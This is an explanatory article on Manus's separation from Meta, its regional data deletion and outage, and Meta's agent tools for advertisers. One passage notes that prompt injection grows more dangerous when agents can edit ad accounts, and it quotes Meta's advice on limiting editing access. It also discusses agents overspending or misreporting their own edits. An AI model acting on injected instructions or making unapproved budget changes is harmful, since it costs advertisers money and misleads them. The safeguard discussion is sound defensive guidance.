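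Manus did not publish a list of the places affected. Users had to look for a notice in the app or by email, and those who had registered with a Facebook account or an Apple ID got only the app notice, because Manus had no email address for them. On 24 August, with the deletion under way, Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) reported that Manus had still not named the jurisdictions or the legal requirement. Manus gave its deadlines in US Eastern and Central European time as well as Singapore time. This may indicate where many affected users lived, but Manus could equally have done it as a courtesy to its largest markets.

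The starting date fits the Chinese rule about restoring the situation that existed before an investment. The rule does not obviously explain why Manus deleted users' data in only some regions. Other countries' laws may be part of the reason, but Manus has not confirmed this.

Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026), a help page, sorts the affected individual accounts into three types. "Pro" is the paid plan for one person.

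| Type | Which affected accounts | What Manus deleted | What happened to a Pro plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opened before 29 December, with no later change to the user's details, and either no active Pro plan or one that began before that date | Tasks created or updated since 29 December, and enabled connectors | The user kept it and received a month's extra credits |
| B | As type A, but with an active Pro plan that began on or after 29 December | The same as for type A | Manus cancelled it, refunded part of the price and gave free access until the deletion |
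| C | Opened on or after 29 December, or opened earlier but with the email address or other details changed since | The whole account | The same as for type B |

Renewing an older subscription did not count as starting a new one. Manus promised to pay refunds automatically within seven days. It also refunded type C users' unused credits and other balances. It stopped selling new subscriptions in the affected regions on 11 August.

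Under these rules, the people Meta had brought to Manus stood to lose the most. If an advertiser in an affected region clicked the Tools entry in February and opened a Manus account, the account was type C because it was opened after 29 December, and Manus deleted all of it. Someone who had used Manus since 2025 normally lost only the newer work, but could also fall into type C by changing an email address in January.

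The rule about updated tasks could also apply to older work. If an advertiser had set up a report in November 2025 and added new figures in March, the deletion covered the whole task.

Agencies faced an additional risk because the outcome for a team account depended largely on its owner. If the owner's personal account was type C, Manus deleted the entire team account, including the work of colleagues who had joined Manus earlier. Only the owner could back up and restore the team's data. An agency whose owner was on holiday for those twelve days in August could have lost every client report it had made with Manus.

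### Backups, connectors and the two-day outage

Affected users had until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August to save their work with a backup tool. They had to run the tool again to save anything they created afterwards. Type C users first had to save their account details to a file, because they could not restore their tasks without it. Manus reopened the service to affected users at 8 a.m. on 25 August and set no deadline for restoring a backup. A type C user who had not made a backup could return only by opening a new account.

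Affected users could not log in during the outage, which ran from Saturday evening to Monday evening on the American east coast. Anyone there who relied on Manus for a Monday morning summary of the weekend's advertising would have had to get the figures from Ads Manager.

The deletion also removed connector authorisations. Manus did not mention the Ads Manager connector by name, but that connector had existed only since early 2026, after the starting date, so an affected advertiser who had connected an ad account would have lost the connection. Manus indicates on the help page that a backup could preserve connectors, but does not explain whether a restored one would work immediately or whether the advertiser would have to approve it with Meta again. Manus promised that connectors on unaffected accounts would stay as they were.

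Manus was deleting its own records, not the advertisements. Campaigns, budgets and past results are stored on Meta's systems, so the shoe shop's owner could have fetched her July figures again, by hand if necessary. Without a backup, she could not have recovered the slides made from those figures, the code that calculated the ratios, or any file in which she had explained to Manus what she meant by "sales".

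### Do the Tools entry and the connector still exist?

No known source settles this for either of them, and the evidence for the Tools entry is older. The page it led to was still online in April. On 11 June, PPC Land described the link in Ads Manager as in "an uncertain state", but did not report that anyone had checked whether it was still in the menu. Meta is not known to have announced its removal. Meta seems unlikely to keep advertising a company it no longer owns, especially one that competes with its own agents, but that is a guess.

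The last firm date for the connector is also 11 June, when Manus was still offering it. There are two later hints that it may have survived. The first is the August promise to leave unaffected users' connectors alone. The second is *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法*, an October article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, which lists a change in advertising data among the events that can now start a task in Manus. The article does not name Meta as the source of that data, which could come from another company's ad system.

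An advertiser can check both by opening the Tools menu in Ads Manager and the list of connectors on Manus's site. Cancelling a Manus subscription may not withdraw its permission to access a connected ad account, so anyone who no longer uses Manus should also remove that permission under business integrations in their Facebook settings.

### Manus since independence

Manus had much higher revenue when it left Meta than when it joined. In December 2025, its annual revenue rate was $125 million. 钛媒体 puts annual recurring revenue at about $400 million by the end of June, and AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a report in The Information of about $500 million. Promotion to Meta's advertisers may have contributed, but Manus was already growing quickly before Meta bought it. 钛媒体 observes that Manus now has to show it can sustain this revenue without Meta's help.

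The founders lead Manus again through its parent company, Butterfly Effect, but no public document shows who owns how much of it or exactly how Meta gave up its shares. In June, according to Sacra, early Chinese backers were trying to buy the company back for roughly the $2 billion that Meta had paid. On 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million from a group led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part. The reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). The company is also hiring in Beijing again and forming a team to build products for China (凤凰网, 2026, *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局*). Manus 2.0, its first major release since the separation, came out on 28 September. Users can now set a task to start when an email arrives or from a calendar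 entry, where previously they could only set a time. Manus says the new version's redesigned agent framework cut running costs by 32% in one test setup, which 吕 notes is not an average.

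## What does Meta offer advertisers instead?

In March 2026, several advertisers reported that Meta had shut down their ad accounts after they connected outside AI agents. Six weeks later, Meta launched an official connection that lets agents such as Claude and ChatGPT create, edit and delete ads, which the Manus connector never allowed. Meta also offers every advertiser its own AI business assistant inside Ads Manager, but some of the features it announced for the assistant in October are still in testing or have no clear release date.

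### The March shutdowns

Reports of lost ad accounts came around the middle of March, just as Meta was introducing the Manus connector. Jon Loomer Digital described two of them. Naman Bansal wrote on LinkedIn about losing 17 ad accounts because of AI, and Tomas Kliment told a similar story. Some advertisers apparently got their accounts back and others did not.

Loomer guessed that Meta had not meant to do it. He reasoned that Meta wanted people to use Manus, but that banning the users of other agents would be too aggressive "even by Meta's standards". He thought it more likely that Meta had failed to allow for the many API requests that agents make. That is possible, but other companies' reporting software had made heavy use of the same API for years. In late April, Loomer instead referred to "presumably unapproved" connections, which would mean that the problem was the software people used,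 not how often it contacted Meta.

Meta does not seem to have explained the shutdowns, so the link to AI is based on what the advertisers believed. Meta disables accounts for many reasons, and people whose agents caused no trouble had little reason to post about it. Loomer still told his readers to stop using outside agents until Meta clarified its position, though he expected the official Manus connector to be safe. This was sensible advice for a business that finds most of its customers on Instagram, because losing the account would cost far more than an agent could save.

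### The reversal of 29 April

On 29 April, Meta announced an open beta of Meta Ads AI Connectors. PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) describes two connectors. Most advertisers would use the ads MCP server, which works through an ordinary chat. The other is a command-line tool for people who write scripts.

"Talk about whiplash," Jon Loomer wrote the next day in *Meta Ads AI Connectors, App Usage Drops, and More* (2026). He asked what had happened to the people who lost their accounts, and decided to let others try the connectors first. On LinkedIn, Francis Teo called the connectors "absolutely worthless" unless Meta addressed the bans officially. In the same discussion, Meta employee Brody K. recommended "the authorized, official connection" over having an agent operate Ads Manager in a browser. An advertiser who uses Meta's own server is presumably less likely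 to be banned for it, but Meta does not appear to have promised this.

Meta launched the connectors two days after China ordered it to undo its purchase of Manus. Loomer thought it "would make sense" that uncertainty about Manus had led Meta to welcome other agents. Nothing beyond the timing seems to support this. Meta could hardly have built and tested the server in two days, and Google and Amazon had already opened their ad systems to agents in a similar way. But China's review had been public since January, so Meta had nearly four months to plan for losing Manus. The review may have affected when Meta launched the connectors, though it would have had good reason to launch them anyway.

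### How the ads MCP server works

Meta hosts the server, so the advertiser does not have to install or program anything. If the shoe shop's owner already uses Claude or ChatGPT, the connection works roughly like this:

1. She adds the address of Meta's server in the AI app's settings.
2. The app sends her to Meta to log in and approve a list of permissions.
3. The agent asks the server which tools are available and receives a description of each one.
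4. She types a request, and the agent picks a tool and fills in details such as the account and the dates.
5. Meta's server carries out the request and sends back figures, a confirmation or an error message.

Setup takes seven or eight minutes, according to Elevarus' *The Meta Ads MCP for Claude*, an agency's guide to the connection. The sample requests in Meta's *Get started* (2026) include listing the user's ad accounts, summarising the campaigns that spent the most in the last 30 days, and creating a new campaign.

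Meta lists seven permissions for developers to request when they connect their own software with an access token. They include ads_management as well as ads_read, so software given all seven can edit campaigns from the start, even if its owner only wants reports. The others cover product catalogues, the business account, Facebook Pages, Instagram and the MCP server. Elevarus warns that a session described as "read-only" can still make changes if the login granted ads_management. It recommends a separate login with only ads_read for agents that write reports.

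In April, Meta described four kinds of tools. By July, Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) listed seven:

- reports on campaign performance
- creating and editing campaigns, ad sets and ads
- creating product catalogues and fixing problems with them
- checking the quality of the data a business sends Meta about its customers' actions, such as purchases
- searching Meta's help articles
- running A/B tests and conversion lift studies
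- reading the log of changes to the account

An agent can now help set up a conversion lift study, Meta's version of the holdout test, which the Manus connector could not do. An agent can also use the log to summarize last week's changes, but the owner would do better to read the campaign history in Ads Manager herself, because the agent would be summarizing its own edits.

On 16 July, Meta opened the server to any developer with a registered Meta app, so software companies could build it into their own products. Agencies and others that manage data for other businesses must first pass a Meta review. Levitan and Patel, who announced the change, say an agent can also delete campaigns and manage custom audiences, which are groups such as past customers.

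Their post includes praise from companies already using the server. Cedric Yarish, co-founder of the advertising software company AdManage, reported a live test on an account with 270 ads. It took 2.4 seconds to find every ad, 1.3 seconds to review performance trends, and less than five seconds to get five recommendations. That is much faster than clicking through Ads Manager, but Yarish did not say whether the recommendations were good. Meta is releasing the tools gradually, so two advertisers with the same agent may not be able to do the same things.

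### What keeps an agent from overspending?

Suppose the shoe shop's owner decides to move Summer Sale's $2,000 budget to Winter Promo because Winter Promo has a higher ROAS. With the Manus connector, she had to change the budgets by hand, which gave her a chance to reconsider. An agent with permission to edit campaigns can move the money in the same chat.

Mistakes also do more harm when an agent can change ads as well as report on them. In Tencent's test of advertising agents, even the best model sometimes got details such as the dates or the campaign filter wrong. Choosing the wrong campaign for a report produces a bad slide, but the same mistake when pausing ads can stop the shop's best campaign.

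Meta's main safeguard is a set of rules that the advertiser can apply to each ad account or catalogue. According to Levitan and Patel, a rule can let an agent read results but not change budgets, campaigns or creative. An advertiser can also require approval for changes and loosen the rules later. At first, people had to set the rules one account at a time, but agencies can now set them for many accounts at once through the Marketing API.

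These rules probably protect an account better than telling the agent to be careful, because they limit what the agent can do on Meta's server. But Levitan and Patel describe read-only and approval-required access as choices, not defaults, and their wording suggests some accounts do not have the rules yet. An owner who has not set any should assume the agent can spend her money.

Meta's ordinary ad review is little help here. According to Meta's *Best Practices*, a new picture or a change of audience sends an ad back for review, but a change to its bid, budget or schedule does not. If an agent misread a request on Friday evening and raised a daily budget from $50 to $500, the change would not trigger a review, and the shop could have spent more than $1,000 by Monday morning.

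Even small edits can do harm if there are too many of them. After a substantial change to an ad set, Meta enters a learning phase while it works out whom to show the ads to. PPC Land reports that this phase typically lasts until the ads have produced 50 of the results the advertiser wants, such as sales. The shoe shop's Winter Promo was credited with $3,000 in revenue, or 30 pairs of shoes at $100 each, so it would not have finished the learning phase in December. An agent that adjusted it every Monday would have kept restarting the phase. Brody K. advised advertisers to remind their agents about the learning phase, which experienced ad buyers already know about.

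The social network X takes more precautions with its own server for advertising agents. *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ten of the server's 23 tools can change a live account, but that every campaign an agent creates stays paused until a person activates it. An advertiser can ask for the same on Meta, where an ad that enters review paused stays paused afterwards. An agency's guide, Digital Applied (2026), suggests using an agent only for reports in the first four weeks and letting it edit only paused campaigns in the next four. After that, it could change live budgets if a person approves each change.

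Prompt injection is also more dangerous when an agent can make changes. In its general advice on connecting agents, Meta (2026) tells users not to give editing access to agents that read untrusted material. An owner who follows this advice can't have the same agent study competitors' websites and then adjust the shop's ads.

### Meta's own assistant

Meta's AI business assistant is a chat panel inside its advertising tools. Meta first offered it to some small businesses in the United States in October 2025, and opened it to all advertisers and agencies in April 2026, a few days before the connectors launched. It works in Ads Manager, Meta Business Suite and Meta's support site for businesses, so there is "no extra tab to manage", according to a Meta release quoted in exchange4media's *Meta expands AI business assistant to global advertisers*.

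Loomer got access in March and asked the assistant how to get better results from his active ads. It analysed them and made recommendations, but he saw no added value because he would get the same advice from Opportunity Score. Opportunity Score is Meta's existing rating of how well an account is set up, and it comes with suggested changes. Meta had built the assistant on this score from the beginning, according to ETCentric's *Meta Boosts AI Ad Tools*. Loomer hoped the assistant would be more useful for support, where Meta's other systems often failed.

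MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out AI Business Assistant To All Advertisers, Agencies* reports two favourable figures from Meta. Businesses using the assistant resolved common account problems at a 20% higher rate, and their cost per result fell by 12% after they applied its opportunity score recommendations. At that rate, a shop that had been paying $25 per sale would pay $22.

The 12% saving is weak evidence for the assistant, because it came after advertisers followed advice that Loomer could already get elsewhere. EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers* still credits the saving to the assistant itself. MediaPost mentions no comparison with similar advertisers who ignored the advice, so some of the saving may have had other causes, such as the time of year.

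The 20% is more relevant to what the assistant adds. MediaPost reports that the assistant can quickly restore disabled accounts, change spending limits, and deal with payment and delivery errors. Advertisers who lost their accounts in March might have welcomed a quick way to restore them, but it is unclear whether this would have worked for accounts that Meta had disabled over outside agents.

By August, the assistant could also do some of the reporting that Meta had advertised Manus for. *The Meta AI Business Assistant Put to the Test*, a review by the agency e-dialog, describes asking it for a graph comparing the click-through rate and spending of the previous month's top campaigns. The assistant made charts like this from a single message, and the user didn't need to export a file.

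### What Meta announced in October

On 6 October, at Advertising Week in New York, Meta announced a more capable version of the assistant. It will have more memory, so it can take into account what an advertiser tried last quarter, its seasonal sales patterns and its stated goals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, reports that the assistant will also be able to produce parts of ads, update targeting and change budgets. Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) adds that advertisers will be able to create campaigns through conversation and describe an audience in everyday language.

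Meta was only testing a feature for uploading a company's strategy and tone guidelines. Hutchinson writes that Meta "is adding" the new editing abilities, but doesn't say which advertisers already have them. In *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that Meta gave selected advertisers a related tool in June for making and testing ads in a brand's own style. The tool was in the Tools tab of Ads Manager, where Meta had put the link to Manus four months earlier.

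Advertisers also carry more of the risk under terms that took effect on 30 October, which make them solely responsible for the changes Meta's AI makes to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). If Meta's software rewrote the shoe shop's ad to promise waterproof boots, and the boots leaked, the shop would be responsible for the claim. The owner therefore has good reason to read every edit before it runs.

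The table compares Meta's assistant and MCP server with the Manus connector. The prices for the two Meta products come from third parties. *Meta Ads AI Connectors*, a page by the software company GoMarble, describes Meta's connectors as free during the open beta. Appalach AI's *Meta Opens AI Business Assistant to All Advertisers* (2026) reports that the assistant needs no extra subscription.

| | Manus connector | AI business assistant | Ads MCP server |
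|---|---|---|---|
| Where the advertiser uses it | Manus's website or app | Ads Manager and Meta's other business tools | An outside AI app, such as Claude or ChatGPT |
| Who supplies the model | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, through Manus | Meta | The company behind the chosen agent |
| What it can read | Campaign results | Campaign results and account problems | Campaign results, catalogues, data quality and the change log |
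| What it can change | Nothing | Account settings such as spending limits; Meta announced changes to ads, targeting and budgets in October | Campaigns, ads, audiences and catalogues |
| Price | Some free credits, then a paid plan | No extra charge | Free during the beta, but the AI app may charge |
| Status | Early beta in March; last confirmed in June | Open to all since April | Open beta since April |

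### Muse and the Meta AI app

The Meta product most like Manus may instead be Muse, a consumer agent that shares its name with Meta's family of language models. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September as a shopping assistant. Three weeks later, Meta extended it to small businesses there and in Canada, with 15 connectors to services such as Shopify, QuickBooks, Slack and Meta ad accounts. Like Manus, it can combine advertising figures with the rest of a business's records.

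Meta says that Muse will not publish, send or spend anything without the owner's approval. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta's Muse agent puts well-known merchants first as it gains ad accounts* that Meta has not said whether Muse can only read an ad account or can also change budgets, bids and targeting once the owner approves. An approval step protects the shoe shop's owner only if she understands what she is approving. She would learn much less from a request to "optimise the campaign" than from a request to raise the daily budget from $50 to $80.

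In August, Meta also added tools for small businesses and creators to its Meta AI app. One suggested request was for an analysis of what had worked on Instagram over the past month, with a new report every Monday, which is close to Manus's scheduled summaries. Users can also connect their Google email, calendar and documents. But Meta's privacy policy allows it to use any data they share to train its AI and target ads, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). Manus said it did not train models on its customers' data. A shop that stopped using Manus to keep its sales records from Meta would have at least as much reason not to connect them to the Meta AI app.

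### Google, Amazon and other platforms

Google also has an official MCP server for its ads, which lets agents read an account but not change it. PPC Land dates it to 7 October 2025 and Digital Applied to 28 April 2026, so they may be describing different releases. Amazon began a closed beta in November 2025 for Claude, ChatGPT and two of its own AI services. PPC Land reports that both companies started mainly with read-only access, whereas Meta allowed editing from the first day. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) reports that TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X also had official servers by November 2026. A shop can therefore have one agent compare its advertising on several platforms, which an assistant owned by any one of them has little reason to do well. The agent still needs the shop's own sales records, because two platforms can count the same sale. If the shop sold 150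 pairs of shoes, Meta might claim 100 and Google 80.
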